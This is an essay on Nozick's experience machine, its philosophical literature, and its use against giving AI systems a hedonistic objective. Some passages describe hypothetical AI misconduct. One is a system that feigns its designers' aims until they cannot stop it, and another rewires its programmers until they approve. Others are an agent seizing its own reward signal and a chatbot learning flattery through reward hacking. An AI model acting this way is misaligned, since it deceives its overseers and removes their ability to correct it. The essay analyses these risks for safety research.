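# The Experience Machine Argument Against Hedonistic AI Objectives

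## The experience machine and what it is used to test

The experience machine is an imaginary device that can give a person any experience they want. The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the thought experiment in the 1970s to ask whether anything matters to people apart from how their lives feel to them. Philosophers have used it mostly against hedonism, the view that pleasure and pain alone determine how good a life is for the person living it. Writers on artificial intelligence have also used it to question whether a powerful AI system should aim to maximize pleasure. Such a system might put people into experience machines, so if life inside one is poor, designers have a reason not to build the system.

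According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine*, ethics manuals once presented hedonism as surely false because of this thought experiment. Experimental studies in the 2010s then cast doubt on the reactions it relies on. In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) argues that the thought experiment gives some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

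### Nozick's two versions

In "The Experience Machine," a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a person floating in a tank with electrodes on her brain. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain to give her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library that businesses have compiled by researching many other people's lives. Every two years, she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose her experiences for the next two years.

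Nozick's section on the experience machine is only four paragraphs long. Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, remarks that it looks like a digression from the book's main argument but has become perhaps the most widely discussed passage in the book. Nozick ended the section by arguing that we are not entitled to assume an animal's feelings are all we have to consider in deciding how to treat it until someone works out what matters to people besides experience and shows that the same things do not matter for animals.

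Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). In this version, the user can have the experience of writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone and being loved in return. She can program anything from a day to the rest of her life, but Nozick asked whether one should enter for the rest of one's life.

The 1974 text already asks about plugging in "for life", with each program lasting two years. The later version drops the interruption between programs. It is therefore not quite right to describe the difference as two years against a lifetime, as commentators often do, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

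The interruption gives people a reason to refuse other than a preference for reality. When the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the 1974 version, some of those who refused said that getting out every two years would be depressing. A hedonist can agree with them, because the misery of each exit makes life in the machine less pleasant. Without the exits, the reader compares a whole life in the machine with a whole life outside it.

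The 1989 text is also clearer about what Nozick was asking. Feldman observes that the 1974 passage never mentions well-being or value. Nozick writes there about what "matters to us", what we desire and what we would choose, so the passage reads like a claim about human psychology. In 1989 he called the question one of value, and asked whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, therefore reconstructs the objection from the later text: plugging in would not be best for a person, hedonism entails that it would be, so hedonism is false. On this reading, the question "Would you plug in?" only serves to prompt a judgment about what is good for someone. That judgment could be sound even when people's choices about the machine come from squeamishness or fear.

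### The stipulations

Nozick stipulated several features of the case so that a reader's answer would depend only on whether anything beyond inner experience matters. Each stipulation removes a reason to plug into the machine, or to refuse, that a hedonist and an anti-hedonist could share.

The thought experiment assumes that the machine reliably delivers whatever experience the user selects. In the 1989 version, "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machine. A hedonist would have good reason to refuse a machine that might break down, since a breakdown could cause great suffering. A life chosen in advance need not be dull, because an optional random device can pick among preselected alternatives and give the user uncertainty. Nozick said it doesn't matter whether anyone could actually build the machine.

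The user forgets having entered the machine and believes that everything inside is really happening, so the thought that it is artificial cannot spoil her pleasure. But if the machine has to remove memories, the person who wakes up inside may no longer be the one who chose to enter, and Nozick himself called plugging in "a kind of suicide". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the survival of the same person as an unstated part of the scenario. Bramble avoids the problem more neatly by imagining that somebody else plugs you in while you sleep. You have no decision to forget, so the machine does not need to alter your memory, and being plugged in still does not seem best for you.

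In the 1974 text, Nozick says that other people can enter too, so nobody has to stay outside to serve them, and he tells readers to ignore who would maintain the machines if everyone went in. This is meant to keep duties to others out of the answer. A parent might think it wrong to abandon her children for the tank and still believe that life in the tank would be better for her. Even so, some survey participants who refused the machine cited their responsibilities to others.

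The thought experiment assumes that life outside the machine is not terrible. Nozick added this proviso only in 1989, when he wrote that the question is not whether the machine is preferable to dire alternatives such as "lives of torture". Nearly anyone might take the machine to escape torture, including people who value reality highly, so that choice would reveal little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests imagining the alternative as a life with an average amount of pleasure, and grants that a person with chronic pain or depression could reasonably want to plug in.

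Nozick also set aside the few moments of distress between deciding and entering, the question of whether you could know that you are not already in a machine, and the question of whether machine experiences make up a real world of their own. He warned readers against answering by applying hedonism. Someone who reasons that the machine must be fine because only experiences matter has not tested hedonism.

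### Well-being and three kinds of hedonism

In philosophy, well-being means how good a life is for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to distinguish it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, for example, is a good quality, but it is not good for the painting. A donation to charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but it may or may not be good for the donor. Well-being can also be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony.

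Three claims about pleasure go by similar names, and the experience machine bears on each of them differently.

The main target of the experience machine argument is hedonism about well-being, the claim that a person's well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Here, "hedonism" means this claim unless otherwise noted. Its simplest form comes from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded classical utilitarianism. He measured the value of a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration.

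Psychological hedonism is the empirical thesis that only pleasure and pain motivate us, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism*. Bentham asserted it alongside his claim about value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak version, on which the desires for pleasure and against pain have some influence on behaviour, from a strong version, on which they determine all of it. Almost everyone accepts the weak version. If people understand Nozick's offer and still refuse the more pleasant life, they seem to be counterexamples to the strong version, and its defenders have to suppose that an unconscious desire for pleasure explains the refusal. Hedonism about well-being could still be true despite such refusals, because people can be wrong about what is good for them.

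Hedonistic utilitarianism is a claim about right action that combines hedonism about well-being with a requirement to maximize everyone's total well-being. Someone can accept hedonism but reject this requirement, for instance by holding that only pleasure benefits people but that nobody may deceive them to produce it. A hedonistic utilitarian might even have a duty to stay out of the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who stayed outside could persuade two or more others to enter, and several blissful lives contain more pleasure than one.

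### Why the case reaches beyond hedonism

The machine can supply any experience, not just pleasure, so the objection applies to every mental state theory. On these theories, well-being depends only on how a life feels from the inside.

Defenders of several views of well-being have to rate a well-programmed machine life at least as highly as a real life that feels the same. One view is that a person's life goes better whenever she believes she is getting what she wants. The machine can give her that belief about anything she wants. Another view, held by some non-hedonists, is that only conscious states are good for us, but that some of them are good for reasons other than pleasantness. If the feeling of understanding a proof is one such state, the machine can produce it. John Stuart Mill's version of hedonism ranks the pleasure of reading Shakespeare above bodily pleasures, and a user can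 program the machine to give her a lifetime of Shakespeare.

Mental state theorists can accept that events in the world, such as winning a Nobel Prize, make a life better, but only by causing pleasure or some other valued mental state. On such a theory, a woman in the tank who has every experience of winning the prize benefits as much as someone who really wins it.

To escape the objection, a theory has to count something outside experience. Feldman has proposed a form of hedonism on which a pleasure adds more to a life when the person takes it in something true, so most machine pleasures are worth less than similar pleasures outside. Lin notes doubts about whether this is still hedonism, and it is no longer a mental state theory. Standard desire theories, on which a life goes well when the person's desires are actually fulfilled, also count things outside experience. Most people want to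 live in contact with reality, and the machine would frustrate that desire. But on these theories the minority who want to enter would be better off inside, which many find hard to accept. Nozick's own case did not rest on desire, since he held that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it".

### What a hedonistic objective would score

In the simplest picture, an AI system's objective is a way of scoring outcomes. The system predicts the outcomes of each available action, scores them, and selects the action with the highest expected score. Designers might write the score as a formula, or they might train the system with rewards until it behaves much as if it had one. Either way, anything the score omits affects the choice only if it changes something the score includes.

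A hedonistic objective scores outcomes only by the pleasure and pain they contain. With Bentham's two measures, intensity and duration, one can write it as

score = Σᵢ ∫ (pᵢ(t) − qᵢ(t)) dt

where pᵢ(t) is the intensity of person i's pleasure at time t and qᵢ(t) is the intensity of their pain. The integral adds up the balance over a life, and the sum adds up the lives. This is the hedonistic utilitarian's standard of right action, turned into an instruction for a machine. (How anyone would measure these intensities is a hard problem of its own.)

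Suppose that one woman writes a great poem and another, in a tank, has exactly the experience of writing it. If their lives feel the same minute by minute, a hedonistic objective gives them the same score. If the woman in the tank feels slightly better, her life scores higher. The objective has no term for whether the poem exists. A designer could add one, but the objective would no longer be hedonistic.

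### The argument against building it

The case against hedonistic AI objectives has three premises:

1. A capable AI system with a hedonistic objective would put people in the experience machine, or in something like it.
2. Life in the machine would be worse for those people than a good life in reality.
3. Designers should not build in an objective that favours what is worse for people.

It follows that designers should not give a capable AI system a hedonistic objective.

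Premise 1 is a prediction that would be false of a system too weak to build such machines. Premise 2 relies on Nozick's thought experiment and shares its limits. The thought experiment compares life in the machine with a good life outside it, so it leaves open whether a person in constant agony would be better off inside. Convinced hedonists reject premise 2 and might regard the outcome in premise 1 as a success.

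Nozick's reader chooses whether to enter the machine, but an AI system might make that choice for her. Forcing people into the machine could wrong them even if hedonism about well-being were true. That objection rests on consent, however, while the three premises concern only whether the people in the tanks would have worse lives.

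## Why an AI told to maximize happiness might build the machine

According to Premise 1, a capable AI system with a hedonistic objective would put people in the experience machine or something like it. This prediction came from a dispute in the early 2000s. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed making human happiness the motive of intelligent machines, and critics answered that such machines would produce happiness in ways nobody wanted.

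### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a machine would search them for loopholes like a clever lawyer. He wanted to give machines something like emotions instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as reinforcement, making them more likely to repeat behaviour that led to human happiness and less likely to repeat behaviour that led to unhappiness. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and act on the predictions.

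Hibbard himself warned against reducing people's happiness to one number, because a machine that maximized average happiness might do so by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and attends most to the one in need. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he later proposed rules based on this warning. The machine should keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible level of happiness, and should try first to help whoever is least happy.

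Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI safety at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the proposal would be fatal. He briefly explained why in a May 2003 mailing-list message, which Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He argued that either a drug he called "euphoride" or an enormous number of microscopic mannequins would satisfy a machine that sought happy faces, voices and gestures.

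The mannequins would feel nothing, so counting them as happy is an error of measurement. People on the drug would feel wonderful, so the drug would remain a problem even if the AI measured happiness perfectly.

### A bad measure of happiness

Yudkowsky explained the measurement problem in *Magical Categories* (2008). Suppose engineers train a system on photographs, some labelled as smiles and some not. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept of "smile" sorts every possible image into smiles and non-smiles, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any set of photographs the engineers could collect would fit a vast number of these concepts.

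One of those concepts is what the engineers intend. Another covers the same photographs in the training set but also includes a molecule-sized model of a smiling face. If the training set contains no such models, it fits both concepts equally well, so which one the system learns depends on how it generalizes.

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a story, which he admitted might not be true, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted even photographs they had held back from training, but it failed the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

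A similar error in a happiness-seeking system could go unnoticed for much longer. While the system is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so its behaviour looks right. Once it can manufacture objects molecule by molecule, it can get smiles more easily by making tiny smiling faces.

Hibbard found this absurd. He replied that machines far more intelligent than people would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not mistake a doll for a person. He also changed the design in 2004 so that the machines would keep relearning what happiness looks like and check their judgments against human agreement. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful system could also manufacture signs of agreement. He added that even a flawless smile detector would not help, since the system could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

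Hibbard's reply answers part of the objection, since greater intelligence should make it easier to tell a doll from a person. But a system that can tell them apart may still have an objective that counts both, just as a person can recognize a forged banknote and still spend it.

The fault here is using smiles as a proxy, an observable stand-in, for happiness. None of this is an argument against hedonism, because a galaxy of smiling mannequins contains no pleasure and would horrify a hedonist as much as anyone else.

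### A good measure of the wrong thing

Even a good proxy for happiness can still leave a problem, as an exchange between Hibbard and another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, illustrates. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard asked critics to assume a machine that recognizes human emotions as accurately as any human and has a good model of what produces long-term happiness in each person. Powell replied that such a machine would locate the brain's pleasure centres and leave them switched on.

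Hibbard answered that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Powell thought that permanently stimulated pleasure centres would amount to long-term satisfaction. He wrote that he would refuse to do this to people because he cared about what they said they wanted, while Hibbard's machine would consider only what made them happy. Hibbard replied that we recognize long-term life satisfaction in people who are active, have love and meaningful work in their lives, and enjoy intelligent conversation. The machine would apply the same standards, so it would judge that a person with permanently stimulated pleasure centres did not meet them. It would also treat what people say as an important part of how they express their emotions.

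Hibbard's answer avoids the drug by giving up the hedonistic objective. If satisfaction requires that a person actually has friends and does useful work, the AI's score includes facts outside her experience. If it requires only that she feel satisfied and sincerely say so, a machine that simulates friends and work would do just as well. Hibbard's list of good things does not make clear which he meant, and a person in the experience machine would meet only the second requirement.

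Yudkowsky gives his own version of the case in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). He recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him he would never take one. When Stock said the pills would be far more fun than doing science, Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said this was a reason to make sure he never tried them.

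Yudkowsky thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. He says he would place no value on a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room that nobody ever entered. He also has two concerns that a hedonistic objective would ignore. He cares whether people reach a happy state through their own efforts, and he would be disturbed if they fell in love with mindless simulated characters, even if they never found out.

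Yudkowsky is describing his own values and the kind of future he wants to bring about. That does not by itself show that the person who takes the pill has a worse life. A hedonist could reply that Yudkowsky cares about scientific discovery as an ideal, separate from his own well-being.

An opponent of pleasure-maximizing AI might try to support such testimony with neuroscience, since people can be wrong about what they want. Wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain processes. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no greater signs of enjoying it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many dopamine-producing neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people. In one experiment, rats that were short of salt for the first time began to want intense doses of it before they had ever found such doses pleasant.

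Like refusals to enter the machine, these results count against strong psychological hedonism but not against hedonism about well-being, because wanting something, as a smoker craves a cigarette, does not show that it is good for the person who wants it.

The experience machine is relevant only to this second kind of fault. Nozick stipulated that the machine works and that the pleasure is real, so a person who refuses it cannot be objecting to a faulty measurement. If Nozick is right, measuring pleasure better would only help an AI system pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

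### From smiles to electrodes

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called both faults "perverse instantiation", meaning that an AI system fulfils its goal in a way its designers did not intend. John Danaher's summary of the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies goes through Bostrom's examples in order. A system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. When its designers forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When it is told to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres and runs them in a permanent "bliss loop".

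The difference between asking for smiles and asking for happiness matters more than Bostrom's single label for both cases suggests. The frozen grin defeats the purpose of anyone who wanted smiles as a sign of happiness, but the bliss loop may give a hedonist exactly what she asked for. Danaher asks to whom these outcomes are supposed to be perverse, and answers that they are perverse to us. A designer who believed that only pleasure matters might be surprised by the electrodes, but she would have no principled reason to remove them.

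Muehlhauser and Helm had drawn the comparison with Nozick directly in an earlier chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce any consistent moral theory throughout the universe. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it to do. It is dangerous because it both has enough power to use methods that nobody expects and follows its instructions literally, without the common sense that people use to fill the gaps in a request.

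The genie's actions under hedonistic utilitarianism would depend on the definition of pleasure it was given. Muehlhauser and Helm first consider a definition from neuroscience, in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, which are not pleasant in themselves. To maximize human pleasure in this sense, the genie could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add the gloss to everything people feel, which the chapter likens to plugging everyone into Nozick's machines. It could also rebuild people's brains so that one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, felt as good as possible. A broader definition that counts any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, would give the genie reason to create trillions of tiny digital minds, each raising its signal to the highest number it could.

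Nozick's machine is only a loose comparison for people whose every sensation came with maximal pleasure, because they would still see the real world and deal with real people. They would not falsely believe that they had written a novel. But success and failure would feel the same to them, as would a friend's arrival and her funeral. This is closer to wireheading, which means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain's reward system directly, without simulating a life.

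A popular version of the scenario mixes up the two faults. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. If dopamine drives wanting more than liking, the drip could leave people craving something they did not enjoy. A hedonist should then reject the drip as a bad proxy for pleasure. To test hedonism, the thought experiment needs a technique that really produces pleasure.

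Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. They apply the same test to other goals. A machine that minimized suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one that maximized satisfied desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. So hedonism is not the only theory with this problem, and a rival theory of well-being is no safer just because it handles Nozick's case better. They favor ideal preference theories, which are based on what people would want under better conditions for judging.

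### What a fixed budget buys

The experience machine takes a lot of resources to produce pleasure because it has to supply a believable world, with a novel to write and friends to talk to. Under a hedonistic objective, these things have value only for the pleasure they cause.

Bostrom (2014) describes how an AI system might make hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. The system could run digital minds in states of euphoria and leave out whatever they did not need for pleasure, such as memory, perception and language. It could also simulate the minds coarsely, replace repeated calculations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

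An example with invented numbers shows how the choice works. Suppose an AI system has 10,000 units of resources to spend on one year of pleasure. It measures the average pleasure of each mind on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most that a human brain can feel. If supporting one mind for a year costs c units and produces p units of pleasure, the whole budget yields

total pleasure = (10,000 / c) × p

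so the system should choose the option with the highest ratio of p to c.

| Use of the budget (invented figures) | Cost per mind (c) | Pleasure per mind (p) | Minds supported | Total pleasure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A better real world | 100 | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Experience machines | 20 | 9 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Wireheading | 5 | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Hedonium | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

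With these figures, the machine produces far more pleasure than improving the world does, but the system does not build it because other options produce even more. For the same resources, wireheading produces more than four times as much pleasure as the machine, and hedonium more than two thousand times as much. Even if every user had the most pleasant experience a brain allows, the machine would produce 5,000 units of pleasure, a quarter of what wireheading produces.

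The ranking doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The machine and the electrode act on the same brain, so the most pleasure each can produce is the same. The machine also has to simulate a life, which takes more resources, so the electrode ranks higher when both produce that maximum.

The experience machine could be the better choice if people got used to constant stimulation and needed variety to keep enjoying themselves. In the example, a wireheaded person's average pleasure would have to fall below 2.25 for this to happen. A system that could build either device might also be able to prevent the brain from adjusting, and hedonium, which need not include human brains, would still be a better choice than the machine.

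The example lets the system create new people and minds. Suppose instead that it may serve only 100 existing people, which rules out hedonium. Wireheading all 100 uses 500 units a year, so the budget lasts 20 years, while the machines would use it up in five. The system would still choose wireheading over the machine unless resources were so plentiful that saving them would not increase happiness.

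Designers could rule out, one at a time, the options that produce more pleasure than the experience machine from the same resources. They might require that all pleasure belong to human beings, which excludes hedonium, and then that those people have varied, lifelike experiences, which excludes wireheading. That would leave the machine. But hedonism gives no reason for either restriction, since each reduces the total pleasure. To exclude the machine as well, the designers would have to require that the experiences be of real things, and the objective would no longer be hedonistic.

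Premise 1 therefore needs its qualification "or in something like it", because a pure maximizer would probably not build Nozick's machine itself. For most people, though, the machine is the most attractive outcome such an objective might produce, since its users keep an inner life that feels rich and human. A wireheaded person has the pleasure without the apparent friendships and achievements, and in a world of hedonium there may be no people left. Someone who thinks a life in the machine is bad because nothing in it is real should think wireheading and hedonium are even worse.

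Someone who objects to the experience machine does not have to think wireheading is worse. If the problem with the machine is deception, a wireheaded person may be better off in that respect, because she need not believe anything false. To find wireheading worse overall, a critic of the machine has to think that people also lose something when they lose the experience of friends and work.

The example also gives people who would gladly enter the machine a reason to oppose the objective. They may like Nozick's offer because it includes a lifetime of poetry and love affairs, which an AI system that counted only pleasure would have no reason to provide. Their objection to wireheading requires only the claim that some experiences are better for us than others that are equally pleasant, so they can make it without accepting Nozick's verdict about the machine.

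Hedonium adds a risk that should worry even a convinced hedonist, which is that the system might measure pleasure incorrectly. To produce pleasure more efficiently, the system removes everything that its definition of pleasure doesn't require. If that definition is slightly wrong, the result could be a universe full of efficient circuits that feel nothing.

All of this assumes a system that scores what happens in the world. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside agents whose only goal is to maximize a reward signal they receive. AI researchers also use the term wireheading for cases where such an agent seizes control of its own reward. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that a system with easy access to its internal states may find this simpler than acting on the world. Such a system would have no use for human pleasure, except perhaps as a means of gaining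 control of the signal.

### Whether an intelligent system would know better

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, thinks these scenarios contradict themselves. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he asks how a system could be intelligent enough to defeat all human resistance and still conclude that benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. He argues that we would question the sanity of a person who suggested rewiring everyone's brain so that they were happiest sitting in bottles, and he sees no reason to call the same suggestion superintelligent when a machine makes it.

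Loosemore traces the scenarios to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which holds that a system that reaches a conclusion cannot then doubt the reasoning behind it. But a highly intelligent system would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and its searches are cut short by limited resources. If its programmers protested that they had never meant the drip, it should treat the protest as evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. He expects a system with such a conflict in its design to notice it and modify itself to be safer.

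The usual reply is that a system can understand an intention without having a motive to fulfil it. In the passage Danaher quotes, Bostrom grants that the system may understand perfectly well that its designers did not intend the electrodes. But its final goal is to make people happy, so what the designers meant matters to it only as a means to that goal. It might even work out what they meant so that it could pretend to share their aims until they could no longer stop it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum response to Loosemore, makes the same point about Yudkowsky's position. On that view, the system listens to the protests and revises its beliefs, but does not change what it does.

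A tax adviser can understand exactly what a legislature meant by a clause and still advise a client to use the loophole in it. Her intelligence helps her find the loophole, but whether she respects the law's purpose depends on what she cares about.

The reply is effective against the claim that a hedonistic maximizer would be incoherent. A system that knows it is fallible has reason to doubt its beliefs, including those about which action would produce the most pleasure. That is not a reason to stop scoring outcomes by pleasure, because the scoring rule is not a belief inferred from evidence. The programmers' protest is strong evidence of what they want, but it counts against the electrodes only if the system's design makes what they want relevant.

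Loosemore also proposes adding checking code to that design, which would compare the system's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but he warned that a system built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why a system that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them without consulting them first. In the longer version of his paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says that Yudkowsky simply assumes that efficiency outranks every other directive, when designers could rank it well below others.

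This is a fair answer to the rewiring scenario, since designers don't have to build a pure maximizer. But safety then depends on how they build the system. Yudkowsky (2006), in another message headed *Re: Two draft papers*, had told Hibbard that the AI does not receive its code and hand it back if the results look wrong. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. A check on the programmers' intentions must be part of that code, and a system that gives the check priority over pleasure no longer has a purely hedonistic objective.

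Hibbard's position is harder to dismiss with Bostrom's distinction, because he wanted to build what machines learned about people into their motives. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he still held that people learn what others value through long, close contact, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do so too. If engineers could connect that knowledge to the system's goals, the system would act on what people value. It is still disputed whether training would connect the right concept. If it did, the system would give people whatever they turned out to value, which might include far more than happiness.

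Checking with the programmers protects only against outcomes they did not intend. Suppose the programmers are convinced hedonists who have thought about wireheading and approve of it. The system asks whether they really mean pleasure and nothing else, and they say yes. There is no misunderstanding for Loosemore's safeguard to correct. An objection to building this system has to show that the programmers are wrong about what is good for people, which is what Nozick's experience machine is supposed to show.

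### How far present systems are from this

The systems in these arguments have an explicit objective and choose whatever scores highest on it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not fit this description well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that they have no goals of their own and take their aims from users' prompts. They also absorb human values, along with human knowledge, from the text they learn from. If someone asks a language model to help make a friend happy, it can draw on the many things people have written about good gifts and kind words, without anyone having to put that knowledge into a formula.

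This resembles the alternative Loosemore had in mind. He contrasted systems that reason from explicit goal statements with systems in which many weak constraints, spread throughout, jointly shape behaviour. The second kind has no single instruction to maximize pleasure, so there is no single place where a mistaken definition could override everything else.

Heylighen goes further and argues that nobody could build the maximizer, because a realistic utility function would have to account for a vast number of interacting variables, and the possible outcomes would multiply too fast for any physical computer to evaluate. This is a strong objection to writing down everything people value, but it is weaker against a hedonistic objective, which leaves most of those values out. A system could also do damage without comparing every possible future, just by finding an option that scores much better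 than the ones its designers had in mind.

Heylighen's argument is a philosophical one about what kind of thing a language model is, and some versions of the problem could still arise without an explicit happiness formula. He accepts that reward hacking is real, meaning that a system in training can exploit a flaw in its reward and score well without doing what its designers wanted. A company that rewarded a chatbot whenever users seemed pleased would be using a proxy much like Hibbard's smiles, and the chatbot might learn to flatter users.

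Flattery of that kind is very different from what premise 1 describes. It comes from a bad measure of what is good for users, and a hedonist could condemn it because flattered people may end up less happy. For an AI to build the experience machine, developers would have to make pleasure itself the objective, measure it accurately, and give the system enough power over people's bodies and surroundings to produce it directly. Yudkowsky's entry *Happiness maximizer* sketches how someone might arrive at such an objective by repeatedly revising the goal. The designer starts with smiling faces, moves to pleasure, then to happiness and "true happiness", and finally tells the system to do what she means. With each revision, it becomes less plausible that one could "just" program the goal.

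## The case that refusing the machine counts against hedonism

Premise 2 is that life in the machine would be worse for people than a good life in reality. Nozick begins his defence of this premise with what a person would give up by plugging in.

### Nozick's three reasons

In 1974, Nozick argued that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Sometimes we want the experience only because we want to do the thing. A father may look forward to the feeling of having taught his daughter to swim, but the feeling appeals to him because he wants her to be able to swim.

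A hedonist could answer that the father really wants the feeling. In an essay for the John Templeton Foundation, *The Experience Machine Beckons. How Should We Respond?* (2026), the philosopher Stephen Law discusses a similar claim, that generous donors give only to enjoy feeling virtuous. Law grants that helping others can feel good but denies that this is usually why people do it. The father's pleasure likewise seems to depend on his already caring about his daughter. Nozick asked why we want to do things rather than just experience them, and left the question open.

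We also want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick called someone who has floated in the tank for a long time "an indeterminate blob", and said there is no fact about whether he is kind, witty or courageous. This seems overstated. A kind woman is still kind while she sleeps, because of how she would act if she woke up, and she need not lose that disposition in a tank. Nozick's claim is more plausible if she has had decades of programmed experience and made no decisions in that time.

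Nozick's remaining reason was that the machine confines us to a reality made by people, while many of us want to stay open to something deeper. He thought this explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs. Some see the drugs as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality, so both sides care about reality. This reason should matter most to religious or mystical readers. A secular reader may not think that living among things people made, such as buildings and books, makes her life worse.

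### The transformation machine and the result machine

Nozick then imagined further machines, each designed to supply something the earlier ones lacked. A transformation machine turns you into the sort of person you would like to be, as long as you remain yourself. A timid woman could use it to become brave and then plug into the experience machine. Nozick thought that surely nobody would do this, so something must matter besides our experiences and what we are like. He did not think the refusal was fully explained by a mismatch between the two, as when a coward has the experiences of a hero, because the experience machine could be limited to experiences that are possible for the sort of person plugged in.

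Perhaps the woman also wants to make a difference to the world. A result machine produces any result that she would have produced, and adds her contribution to any joint effort. She could then be brave, have the experience of developing a vaccine, and leave behind a real vaccine that saves children, but she would not have developed it herself. Nozick found it most disturbing that these machines live our lives for us, and suggested that we want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality.

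The series works by elimination. If people still refuse after a machine supplies some good, that good cannot be the only thing the earlier machine lacked. It may still be one of the things missing, so character and results can both matter even if neither is enough.

Nozick's "surely" is the weak point, because the offer improves at each stage. Someone who would turn down the plain machine at once might hesitate over one that made her brave and saved the children. Her hesitation would suggest that much of her original objection was about character or results, but it would not help a hedonist, since neither is an experience.

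### From refusal to a claim about well-being

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested the 1974 version on 79 students, and 66 refused the machine. Even if most people would refuse it, a further argument is needed to show that hedonism is false.

The simplest argument is a deduction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out and rejects. It claims that the vast majority of reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, that reality is therefore good for people in itself, and that hedonism is therefore false. The first inference is invalid because it moves from what people value to what is good for them. For example, most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't necessarily making a mistake.

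A defender could repair the deduction by adding that whatever most people value for its own sake is good for them. But that makes desire the standard of well-being, which a hedonist denies. In *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, Baber (2008) argues that the whole thought experiment presupposes this desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, so its results cannot support or undermine any theory, including that one. Her objection works against the repaired deduction but is less convincing against Nozick, who did not rest his case on desire.

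The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an inference to the best explanation as more convincing. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is valuable in itself. This conclusion is only probable, and another plausible explanation would weaken it. Similarly, several people smelling gas in a building is good evidence of a leak, but weaker evidence if a crew is laying tar in the street outside.

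Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure how much the refusals support the conclusion. Let V be the hypothesis that contact with reality is good for people in itself, H be hedonism, and R be the fact that most people refuse. Then

P(V | R) / P(H | R) = [P(R | V) / P(R | H)] × [P(V) / P(H)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of widespread refusal is 0.9 if V is true and 0.3 if hedonism is true. Widespread refusal would then triple the odds of V against hedonism. But people might well refuse even if hedonism were true, because they distrust the technology or prefer to leave things as they are. If those motives raise the probability of refusal under hedonism to 0.8, refusal increases the odds by only an eighth. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how well these other explanations can be ruled out.

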